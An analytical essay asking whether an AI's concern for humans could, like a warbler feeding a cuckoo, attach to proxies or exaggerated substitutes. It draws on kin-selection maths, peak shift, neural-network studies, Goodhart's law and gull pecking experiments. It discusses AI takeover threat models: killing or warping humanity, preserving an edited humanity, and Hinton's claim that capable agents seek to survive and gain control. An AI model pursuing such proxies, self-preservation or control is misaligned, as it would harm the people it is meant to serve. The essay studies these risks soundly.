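# Misdirected care in humans and animals as evidence about AI concern for humans

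## The argument that an AI's concern for humans would attach to something else

The common cuckoo does not raise its own young. The female lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, often a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the warbler's eggs and chicks out of the nest. The warbler then feeds the cuckoo chick insects for some weeks, and the chick grows to several times the warbler's weight. Biologists call the cuckoo a brood parasite and the warbler its host. Warblers feed whatever begs in their nests. This habit usually works because the begging chick is nearly always their own offspring, but it also leads a host to feed the cuckoo that killed its young.

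Animals and people sometimes direct care at unlikely recipients. Monkeys carry dead infants, and people grieve for characters in novels. Some writers on advanced AI see a warning in such cases. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their dispositions by hand. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on a large body of examples. Natural selection has shaped parental care over millions of generations, yet warblers still feed cuckoo chicks. Training might likewise produce an AI that directs its concern for people at something that merely resembles them in the respects that mattered during training.

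The *target* of a caring disposition is the set of beings that selection or training shaped it to benefit. For the warbler, the target is its own chicks. A *cue* is a perceptible feature that usually accompanies the target and triggers care, such as a begging call. A *proxy* is whatever a person, animal or trained system pursues in place of the target because the two occurred together in the past. A *substitute* is a being or object outside the target that receives care, such as the cuckoo chick. A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one, as when a bird leaves its own egg to sit on an oversized model egg.

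The cue, which the carer perceives, is easy to confuse with the proxy, which the carer pursues. In a warbler the two are closely related. In an AI the proxy could be quite abstract, such as a high approval rating or text that sounds as if a contented person wrote it. Nobody could identify the proxy from the system's behaviour as long as contented people and contented-sounding text kept occurring together.

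### The argument in steps

With those terms the analogy comes out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection shaped parental care to benefit offspring, but the disposition it produced responds to cues that usually accompany offspring.
2. Where cue and target come apart, care follows the cue. Substitutes then receive care, and a supernormal stimulus can receive more of it than the target does.
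3. Training shapes an AI in a relevantly similar way. It keeps whatever dispositions score well on the training examples, and on those examples concern for people and concern for some proxy of people may score alike.
4. A very capable AI would have many options that its training never covered, among them finding or making things that fit the proxy better than living people do.
5. Therefore, even if training gives an AI something that deserves the name of concern, that concern would probably attach to something other than real people, and real people would get little of it.

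Different people proposed different steps of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that evolution and training both produce proxies. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that hosts online discussion of AI risk, suggested that an AI might prefer an exaggerated human to an actual one.

The argument has two gaps even before the evidence is considered. First, the warbler lost its brood because the cuckoo chick threw it out, not because the warbler preferred the cuckoo. The most familiar example of misdirected care therefore does not show that a substitute draws care away from its original target, which the conclusion requires. Second, the warbler appears not to know what a cuckoo is, whereas an AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity would know what a human being is. Anyone who applies the example to AI has to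 explain why that knowledge would not help.

### How little concern would be enough

The argument applies only to an AI that has some concern for someone. It matters because some people hope that even a very small amount of concern would be enough to protect humanity. A system in control of a large part of the universe's matter and energy could keep humanity alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of it, so an AI that cared about people even a trillionth as much as it cared about everything else might spare them. Weak concern for humans could therefore be enough, but concern that attached to something else might not protect them at all.

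The fullest discussion of this dispute took place in 2023, in the comments under Soares's essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". Soares argued that a broad concern for the flourishing of other minds is part of the human inheritance, and that an AI would not acquire it just by becoming intelligent. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, accepted this narrow claim. He objected to a further suggestion he saw in the essay and in Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

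Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping whatever weak agents exist to get what they want. He argued that humans have some of it. People care a little about actual cows getting what they want, and not only about how cows look, which some highly optimised cow-shaped object would satisfy better. When people kill cows, it is because doing so helps them considerably with something else, not for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thought that humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as assigning a probability of about 90 per cent to an AI having kindness below one part in a trillion, and he found it odd to be so confident of a figure a million times lower than in humans, the only case anyone has observed.

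The example of the cow-shaped object addresses the second premise. If human concern for animals were concern for a bundle of cues, a better bundle ought to satisfy it, and Christiano claims that it would not. He also considered the explanation that kindness is "just" a misfiring of care for kin or attachment to babies. Even if it is, developers also select AI systems for doing things that people like and for appearing kind, and Christiano saw no reason why that selection should misfire into kindness less readily than selection on primates did. A related explanation is that the genome carries too little information to specify "kin" precisely, so it encoded something cruder. Christiano replied that people can tell kin from strangers and the powerful from the weak quite well, and still care a little about all of them. He sees misdirected care as good news because it shows how easily selection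 can produce some kindness without aiming for it.

He did concede that selection stopped shaping humans, in any way that mattered here, while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. If developers train a system long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability, it will lose that kindness.

Soares replied that Christiano's notion of kindness was underdefined, and renamed it "pseudokindness" to avoid the word's warm associations. He argued that the preferences of the weak can be satisfied in many ways. An AI might grant wishes, for example, and only the most careful humans would survive having theirs granted. He also asked whether an AI would help a baby grow up. He doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense at all, and guessed that people who met young aliens would teach them the meaning of friendship rather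 than fulfil their desires. Finally, he restated the fourth premise, arguing that however strong an agent's concern for something is, it will not spend even a trillionth of its resources on that thing if there is a close alternative that it likes better and that would absorb the same resources.

Christiano thought this misdescribed how people ordinarily help. He argued that most people would try something else if they saw that the creatures they were trying to help hated the help, and that they could notice the creatures didn't want to die without a complete theory of what was good for them. In response, Soares came to think it more likely than before that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He also allowed that arbitrary drives might produce a preference about existing agents often enough to give it a probability of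 at least one in a thousand.

Habryka's objection is the closest to the cuckoo case. He thought it plausible, though on balance unlikely, that an AI of roughly human ability would share something like the human concept of kindness. He did not expect that concept to survive as the AI became far more capable and revised the categories in which it thinks. If an AI did extend consideration to something human-like, he expected its reference point to be an idealised human, a superstimulus that the AI would consider a better recipient of kindness than the people now alive. As an illustration, which he called very speculative, he suggested that for a language model this might be a cognitive process much better optimised for producing internet text than any living person is. He thought few such superstimulus humans would count as human by his own standards.

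Habryka applied the same reasoning to himself. He does not really know what it means for a rat to want something, so he could imagine that his instinct of kindness towards rats, once he worked out what it amounts to, would favour some archetype of a rat that is not much like a rat. He also compared how the AI would come to see human preferences with how a modern person sees the old gods. A believer from an earlier age might be baffled that later people do nothing for the spirits that make the crops grow, when those people have not become callous but simply no longer believe in such spirits.

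Christiano answered that this is an empirical claim about what minds do when they think for a long time, and that it seemed implausible for the minds under discussion. He did not believe that humans, given time to reflect, would stamp out 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing beings. Another commenter argued that an AI with even a trace of kindness would steer its own development away from any result it could foresee and would find horrifying. Habryka replied that the process would not feel horrifying to the AI, but would horrify him, because the AI would not share the principles by which he would want to reflect. A third commenter disputed the step from caring to maximising, arguing that a nice person does not try to be as nice as possible, and that someone can be disposed to respect the weak without seeking out whatever would trigger that disposition most strongly.

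I think that last point is the most damaging to the superstimulus version, though nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle it. Christiano's own example is also weaker than it seems. One participant loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but said he would not mind a future without chickens. That is a kind of concern for actual animals, but it would not keep the species going.

### Caring a little, and about what

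Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the matter in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea that alignment (the fit between an AI's aims and human ones) is a single scale on which a system that behaves well 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice. Christiano's hope works if an AI gives a tiny weight to the whole of human values, because the AI would then leave humans a small but decent future. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with only some parts of human values is a different case. Their extreme example is a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that has every human value except the taste for novelty, and so repeats the same best day for ever. They do not expect this to happen, but use it to show how much can be lost when one value is missing.

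Their more pertinent case is an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism, which observers might well call humane. The mature system might then preserve humanity, but in a version edited to suit its other preferences. They suggest that people who love nature would do something similar if they had the means. Even a conservationist might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. A preference for preserving something operates alongside other preferences, which also affect the thing preserved.

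Suppose, they continue, that an AI did pick up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want". If Anyone Builds It lists ways in which that could go wrong:

- The AI grants every wish, with no safeguards, until someone wishes for the end of humanity.
- It keeps people apart so that they cannot kill each other, and most of them ruin their own minds or lives with the wishes it grants.
- It builds a small world that satisfies every apparent preference, including those for spite and vengeance.
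- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets people change, but tilts the change towards its own odd tastes.
- It counts nearly all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.
- It moves human minds into a simulation and leaves them alone there, and the first to master the environment become permanent dictators.

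Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that an AI would never start down such a path, or would take a much stranger one.

The list mixes two kinds of failure. In the nematode case, as in the warbler's nest, care goes to the wrong beings. In most of the other cases, it goes to the right beings but is guided by a bad idea of what is good for them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) describes a mild form of this second failure, in which AI systems remove every difficulty and people lose the capacity to care about anything themselves. The evidence from cuckoos and pets is relevant to the first failure but has little bearing on the second. The edited humanity case falls somewhere between the two, since the AI starts with real people and changes them until they fit the proxy.

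### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also sees parental care as a source of hope. In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. He does not think people can keep such a system submissive, and the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build the equivalent in AI (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

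Hinton still supported the idea in 2026. He called it "the best I can do here, so far" at a Toronto conference, as quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, and repeated it in October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. The proposal still has no established method, although Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has trained networks to preserve care in a small simulated world.

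Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. In Tenerife he again described the cry as the means by which the baby controls her, as reported in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). In Hinton's example, then, the weak control the strong through a cue, as a cuckoo chick controls a warbler, and anything else that produced the right sound could in principle do the same.

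He answers the worry that a superintelligence would delete the instinct by comparing it to a mother woken at night. According to ABC Color, he says she might wish to sleep but would not want to lose an instinct whose loss would harm her child. By the same reasoning, an AI able to rewrite its own code would want to keep its concern for people. This is a reasonable argument that care would last, but it assumes that the care has the right object to begin with. An AI whose concern had settled on a proxy would protect that concern just as firmly, for the same reason.

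In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré objected that the maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton needs. She pointed out that many women feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and that research keeps finding that mothers and infants often learn their attachment over time. This is an objection to the word "instinct" more than to the proposal, since Hinton could accept care that an AI learns. But it changes what the parental case can show, because if attachment grows through contact, its object depends partly on who is there while it grows. Adoption succeeds this way, but it remains unclear what an AI would attach to when most of its contact with people is through their text.

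### Four questions for the evidence

Christiano and Habryka base their arguments on what human care is like, and Hinton bases his on what a mother's care is like. Much of this can be observed. The answers to four questions affect how far known cases of misdirected care support the argument.

1. Does care reach beings that it was not selected to benefit? The first two premises need it to, and the rate matters as much as the fact. A disposition that errs in one nest in a hundred gives weaker support than one that errs whenever it gets the chance.

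2. Do exaggerated versions draw more care than the real thing? Habryka's idealised human depends on this. A carer might accept a substitute and still prefer the original when both are present.

3. Does the substitute take care away from the original? The name for such a loss is *displacement*: a loss of care for the target caused by care for a substitute. A household that dotes on a dog and looks after its children no worse for it shows misdirected care without displacement. An AI like that might be harmless to people, however strange its other attachments.

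4. Does a carer who knows the facts correct the error? Some care is *cue-triggered*: perceived features set it off, whatever the carer knows about the being that shows them. Other care is *concept-mediated*: it depends on what the carer takes the being to be, and so can change with knowledge. Knowledge may also leave an attachment standing because the carer approves of it. *Reflective endorsement* means continuing to stand by an attachment after learning where it came from and what it attaches to. An AI that knew exactly what humans are would correct a misdirected concern only if its concern were concept-mediated and it did not endorse the substitute.

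## Why selection and learning produce care that responds to cues

A warbler that fed only its own chicks would never raise a cuckoo. Theoretical work in biology and psychology gives several reasons why selection and learning rarely produce care this precisely targeted.

### Relatedness and the cues to it

The standard account of why animals help their relatives comes from W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964 while still a doctoral student in London. A gene that leads an animal to help another at some cost to itself can spread if the recipient is likely enough to carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule puts the condition as

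rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and both are measured in offspring. The remaining term, r, is relatedness. It measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. Between parent and offspring r is usually one half, so a parent that gives up something worth 1 to itself comes out ahead if the chick gains more than 2. For an unrelated chick r is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

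A bird can perceive where a chick is, how it looks and sounds, and how long it has been there, but not whether the two of them are related. Selection can therefore act only on rules that use such cues, such as "feed whatever begs in the nest". Such a rule spreads if it increases the bird's inclusive fitness on average, across all the chicks that trigger it. Suppose that nine in ten of the chicks begging in warbler nests are the nest owner's offspring and the tenth is unrelated. Their average relatedness to the owner is 0.45, so selection favours feeding all of them, including the unrelated chick, whenever b is more than about 2.2 times c.

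This difficulty would remain even if the genome had room to specify "kin" precisely, because genomes have to work through the senses, which do not detect kinship. An AI system with better information than a warbler has might therefore escape this source of error.

### How sure a parent needs to be

The cues that distinguish offspring from strangers overlap, so a parent can mistakenly accept a stranger or reject its own young. The biologist Kern Reeve worked out in 1989 how an animal should balance the risks of these two mistakes. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), which Reeve co-wrote, reviews the research that followed.

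The simplest version takes a few lines. Let p be the probability, given everything the parent can perceive, that a begging chick is its own. Rejecting its own chick costs the parent B, and feeding a stranger costs it C. The expected loss from rejecting is then pB, and the expected loss from feeding is (1 − p)C. Feeding is the better policy when

pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

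If B is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a parent should feed many chicks that are probably not its own. If each of ten chicks has a 20 per cent chance of being the parent's, feeding them all leads to about eight mistakes and a total loss of about 8, while rejecting them all leads to about two mistakes but a loss of about 20.

This is Hamilton's rule again, adjusted for doubt. A parent that rejects its own chick forgoes a net gain of B = rb − c, and one that feeds an unrelated chick wastes C = c. The condition then becomes (pr)b > c, so the chance of being wrong reduces the effective relatedness from r to pr.

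Engineers apply the same reasoning to fire alarms, which they set to go off too easily because a missed fire does more harm than a false alarm. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended it to human judgment. They argued that selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if that bias leads to more mistakes. In their tests on courtship, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. Haselton and Buss expected such a gap because they thought trusting an insincere suitor harmed ancestral women more than doubting a sincere one. The participants were American undergraduates, and the difference between the two groups' ratings does not show which group was mistaken.

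They also held that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest, but predicted that men would judge a sister's intentions correctly, because a mistake would harm a relative. In a second study, they found a condition in which men corrected the bias. So a tendency towards generous errors can have exceptions, at least where a particular error did harm often enough for selection to act on it.

The formula above is in terms of a probability, while a parent has only the cue. Let L be the number of times more common a given appearance is among the parent's own chicks than among strangers, and let q be the share of its own chicks among all those it meets. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, feeding pays when

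L > (C/B) × (1 − q)/q.

With B at 10 and C at 1 as before, if half the chicks are strangers, the parent should reject a chick only if its appearance is more than ten times as common among strangers as among the parent's own chicks. If one chick in ten is a stranger, the threshold rises to ninety times. So when strangers are rare, a parent can be very tolerant, even of a chick that looks quite wrong.

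The cuckoo fits these numbers less well than one might expect. Raising a cuckoo takes weeks of work and may keep the host from breeding again that season, so C is not small. If C equals B, the threshold is 50 per cent, and accepting an odd-looking chick is worthwhile only if cuckoos are uncommon or looks are a poor guide to whether a chick is the host's own. Field studies have to measure how common cuckoos are. Arnon Lotem's model of how hosts learn to recognise chicks offers another explanation for why hosts accept cuckoos.

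Reeve's models predict that animals will become stricter where strangers are more common or do more harm, and more lenient where strangers are rarer or do less harm. Honeybees, for instance, let in more bees from other hives when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less damage. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers citing Reeve, 45 of which drew a hypothesis directly from his models. About 80 per cent of those agreed with the prediction, 9 per cent disagreed and the rest agreed in part.

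That is a good record, but it comes mostly from social insects telling nest-mates from outsiders. Only about 8 per cent of the kin-recognition papers dealt with parents and offspring. In one of the failures, an experimenter clipped the wings of parent common waxbills, small finches that host a parasitic bird called the pin-tailed whydah. The experimenter expected the hampered parents to become choosier about nestlings with artificially coloured mouths, but those nestlings survived about as well as the others. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parents may have invested more in the current brood because their own prospects had worsened.

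The same calculation can apply when the stranger is not a chick, or not even alive. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) applies acceptance thresholds to encounters between species and between living and nonliving things. Mistaken care can persist if it does the carer little harm, whatever receives it. This is a reason to expect care for substitutes to be widespread but mostly to do the carer little harm.

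A parent can feed a chick that has a 20 per cent chance of being its own without holding any false belief. Its mistakes come from uncertainty, and if it knew that p was zero, it would gain nothing by feeding, whatever the values of B and C. However, selection may produce an animal that starts feeding at a fixed level of some cue that worked well in its ancestors' conditions, rather than one that estimates p afresh each time. The threshold model therefore predicts generous errors whether care is cue-triggered or concept-mediated.

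### How the strongest response can move past the real thing

A carer may also come to prefer an exaggerated version of a cue to the original, and the formula with L can produce that preference. Suppose that the width of the open mouth averages 5 units in a bird's own chicks and 4 in strangers, and that both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. L is then e raised to the power x − 4.5, where x is the width of the mouth. It is about 1.6 at a width of 5 and about 33 at a width of 8. Hardly any real chick of either kind has a mouth 8 units wide, yet a parent applying the formula would treat such a mouth as much stronger evidence that a chick is its own than a mouth of the average width for its own chicks.

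Psychologists found a milder effect, called *peak shift*, in experiments on learning. An experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not for responding to a similar one, then presents a range of others. The animal often responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

The usual explanation, from the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937, starts from generalisation. An animal that learns to respond to one signal also responds to similar signals, as a pigeon does in the example given by Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*. Learning not to respond spreads to similar signals in the same way. The animal's behaviour reflects the difference between the two tendencies. Suppose that the tendency to respond is a bell curve of height 1 centred on 5, and the tendency to hold back is a bell curve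 of half that height centred on 4, both of width 1. The net response at x is

R(x) = exp(−(x − 5)²/2) − ½ exp(−(x − 4)²/2).

| Stimulus | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5.3 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Moving from 5 to 5.3 slightly weakens the tendency to respond, but it weakens the tendency to hold back by a larger amount. Responding therefore peaks near 5.3, a value the animal never met in training.

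The shift is small: the best stimulus draws about 6 per cent more response than the rewarded one, a stimulus of 5.6 draws no more than the rewarded one, and a stimulus of 7 draws little. Under the formula for L, however, a stronger cue is always better. Both rules rank 5 above 4, so testing an animal on those two values could not tell them apart. The rules differ only on stimuli outside the training range.

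Peak shift also depends on which stimuli the learner has to reject. If training includes a second unrewarded stimulus at 6, with the same effect as the one at 4, the peak returns to exactly 5. Similarly, a carer that had learned to tell infants from older children might well prefer an exaggerated infant face if it had never seen one before, but might not if it had learned to ignore such faces.

### Neural networks and long tails

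In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) argued that recognition mechanisms have "inevitable biases in response", and that these biases might be enough to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Their evidence came from artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple connected units whose connections change during training.

According to Kamo, Enquist and Arak presented simplified pictures of birds to the networks on a small artificial retina. They trained the networks to accept a bird with a long tail, which represented a male of the right species, and to reject one with a short tail. When tested on new pictures, the networks responded more strongly to some birds with tails longer than any in the training set than to the correct male. If such a bias were inevitable, any system that learned whom to care for by telling cases apart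 would risk preferring an exaggerated version of the right recipient to the real one.

Other researchers soon questioned the result. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995) criticizes the whole approach, arguing that such simple networks may not work like the recognition systems of real animals, and that their response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel either peak shift or supernormal responses. It also argues that more sophisticated networks do capture known properties of real vision.

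Kamo, working with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, then rebuilt the model with what Kamo describes as the same architecture and training pictures. The network had a six-by-six retina, ten intermediate units and one output. They trained it with a genetic algorithm, which copies the better networks with small random changes over many generations. A network scored well for accepting the right male and badly for accepting the wrong species or a random image. The trained networks accepted unfamiliar pictures that resembled the right male, but they accepted the right male most often. Kamo concluded that the original result was "completely wrong" and came from a poor choice of training procedure.

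That verdict is probably too strong, because the same thesis found that more exaggerated signals evolved when each generation of networks learned its preferences afresh instead of inheriting them. Kamo also found that networks learned much better when the same 20 random images were used throughout than when every generation got new ones.

*Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (Bullock and Cliff, 1996) challenged a related claim. Enquist and Arak had reported in a 1994 follow-up study that networks which must recognise a pattern from different angles come to favour symmetrical patterns. Bullock and Cliff repeated the simulation 20 times and also got symmetrical patterns. But the original model rotated each pattern only in steps of 90 degrees, and real objects seldom turn that way. When Bullock and Cliff used steps of 22.5 degrees, the patterns became more uniform in colour, and those that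 began with left-right symmetry lost it. The networks had favoured uniformity all along, and the coarse rotation had made this look like a preference for symmetry.

Together, these studies undermine the claim that unintended preferences are inevitable in trained networks. Networks often have such preferences, but the preferences depend on details of training that an experimenter might consider unimportant. There is some evidence that the preferences of real animals similarly reflect their evolutionary history. *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs* (Phelps, Ryan and Rand, 2001) combined network models with experiments on female frogs to study how past selection shapes the response to mating calls. For an AI, this would mean that a preference for exaggerated versions of people would depend largely on its particular training, and that the general tendency of networks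 would be a poor guide to whether it had one.

### Noise, extremes, interference and exploitation

The carers described so far react to whatever they meet. An agent that searches for the best fit to a proxy, or makes it, is more likely to end up with something that fits the proxy but not the target. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens. In their basic model, a regulator has a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and selects whatever scores above a cut-off on the proxy.

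Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, so that choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. Suppose that begging depends equally on a chick's hunger and its natural loudness, and that the two vary independently in normal distributions with the same spread. A chick whose begging is 4 units above average can then be expected to be only about 2 units hungrier than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is mild, since the loudest chick still tends to be hungry. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, because an agent can allow for random error it knows about.

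Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its relation to the goal no longer holds. The relation may have been an approximation that worked only in ordinary cases, or a different process may take over beyond a certain point. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it can withstand. The bird that leaves its own egg for an oversized model also fits this pattern, as does Habryka's idealised human. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem of noise to estimating within the range of one's data, and extremal Goodhart to guessing beyond it, where behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

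In causal Goodhart, the regulator interferes with the proxy, or with something connected to it, and breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters marks raises scores without teaching students anything. Similarly, a parent who sedated a hungry baby would stop the crying without feeding the baby. Studies of animal care are unlikely to reveal much about this variant because most animals have few ways to produce the cues they respond to, whereas an AI that valued contented-sounding text could write that text itself.

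Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the reward. The cuckoo fits this variant fairly well, although its chick exploits the host because of natural selection rather than any plan. The warbler is therefore a less general example than it first appears. Its rule fails so badly because another species has evolved to exploit it. An AI's concern for people would face comparable pressure only if something stood to gain by attracting that concern.

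The comparison with Goodhart's law is imperfect because the AI itself may simply want the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator wants the goal and uses the proxy for lack of anything better, so it has a reason to correct the mismatch once it notices. AI developers are in that position, for example when they train a language model too hard against a *reward model*, a network that imitates human judgments of the language model's outputs. An AI that wants the proxy would have no reason of its own to regard the mismatch as a mistake.

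### How common and how large the errors are

These models show when to expect errors, but how often the errors occur and how large they are depend on quantities that the theory does not specify. If B is 10 and C is 1, a parent should accept a chick that has at least a 9 per cent chance of being its own. If the two values are swapped, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. In the peak shift example, raising the curve for holding back from half to nine-tenths of the height of the curve for responding increases the advantage of the best exaggerated stimulus from 6 per cent to about 30 per cent.

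It is similarly uncertain how much harm comes from pursuing a proxy very hard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. A very high score can still indicate something good if such gaps are extremely rare, as in a bell curve. If they are more common, the highest scores may come mostly from the gaps, and further optimisation can work against the goal. A superintelligence searching for the best recipient of its concern would be looking at those extreme cases, while a warbler chooses among the few chicks in its nest. We could therefore learn little from even an accurate count of the warbler's mistakes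 about how far the AI's choice would lie from a real person.

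## Laboratory experiments on infant features in people, animals and products

An experimenter can offer an animal cues that no real egg, chick or parent has. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made this method famous. His *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) argued that in inborn behaviour an animal reacts only to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest. Male sticklebacks attacked crude fish models with red bellies much more than realistic models without any red. Gulls would sit on many rounded objects other than eggs, with widely varying sizes and colours.

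### Dummy eggs and model beaks

Sitting on eggs is parental care, so experiments with fake eggs are directly relevant to the argument. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* describes how Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, decorated about 200 fake eggs with different patterns. He also made glass, square and giant eggs, and took them all to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Researchers have reported that herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers show supernormal responses to eggs of particular sizes or colours. Some small songbirds preferred a dummy so large that they kept sliding off it.

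A bird sitting on a giant dummy egg cannot warm its own egg somewhere else, so a lasting preference for the dummy would displace care for the real egg. But the experimenter created this choice by putting both eggs within the bird's reach. How often birds face such a choice in the wild depends largely on brood parasites.

Textbooks more often illustrate supernormal stimuli with herring gull chicks. A hungry chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's lower bill, and the parent brings up food. An earlier researcher, Goethe, showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its patch painted yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen extended the test with cardboard heads whose patches differed in colour and position, and counted the pecks.

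In Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although people often cite his experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. His data sheets and models stayed in Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and eventually reached the biologist Carel ten Cate. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's, reproduces the summary of an essay in which ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's later accounts gradually diverged from the data, even on how and when he had done the experiment.

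Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then repeated the work with replicas of the models. When they showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, it did not get the most pecks, because the chicks lost interest in the model they saw most. When they showed all the models equally often, it did get the most, and the other models kept the same order as before. Tinbergen had never shown the models equally often, but he was roughly right about what would happen if he did. A count of pecks therefore depends on how tired a chick is of an object as well as how much the object attracts it.

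A red patch on a yellow bill is a natural cue for gull chicks to peck. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck described a supernormal stimulus, a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near the tip. They reported that chicks pecked at it more than at a model of a parent's head, but they did no statistical test. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did test this statistically, in a related species on an island in the Bristol Channel. In her first comparison, the rod drew 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds and an ordinary model head drew 17.1. She then added the rod's features to the model head one at a time.

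| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 | |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Rod with all four features | 20.9 | 10.5 |

Only the results for the striped head and the rod differed from those for the ordinary head by more than chance would explain. The four separate gains add up to about 10.9, close to the rod's 10.5. This is a very pure form of cue-triggered behaviour, because the chicks seem to respond to each feature separately and add up the responses. The total can be high even when the object looks nothing like a gull.

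Even so, the rod is a weaker example of runaway exaggeration than its fame suggests. Chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and less at rods of 10 or 12 millimetres, so the response peaks, as in peak shift, rather than rising indefinitely. The chicks also tended to choose food that shared the rod's stripes, redness or thinness. Ross-Smith took this as some evidence that the pecking reflects an inborn food preference, though she could not rule out an accident of the chick's nervous system. If she is right, chicks may prefer the rod partly because it looks like food, and that part of the preference would be unrelated to parents.

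The size of the preference also depended on which other models the chicks saw. In another test, where most of the models had at least three of the rod's features, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, which was not a significant difference. Ross-Smith suggested that so many attractive models had raised the chicks' pecking in general. If so, exposure to exaggerated versions made the chicks more responsive to the ordinary head, which is the opposite of displacement.

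Experience also changed the response. Among chicks that had spent time with their parents, the younger ones pecked readily at flat cardboard heads, while heavier and presumably older ones preferred solid models and real heads. Tinbergen had described a similar pattern in a cichlid fish. A male reared alone would court a silvery ball, but males raised normally never courted any model, however accurate. In both species, contact with their own kind seems to have made an initially crude response more selective.

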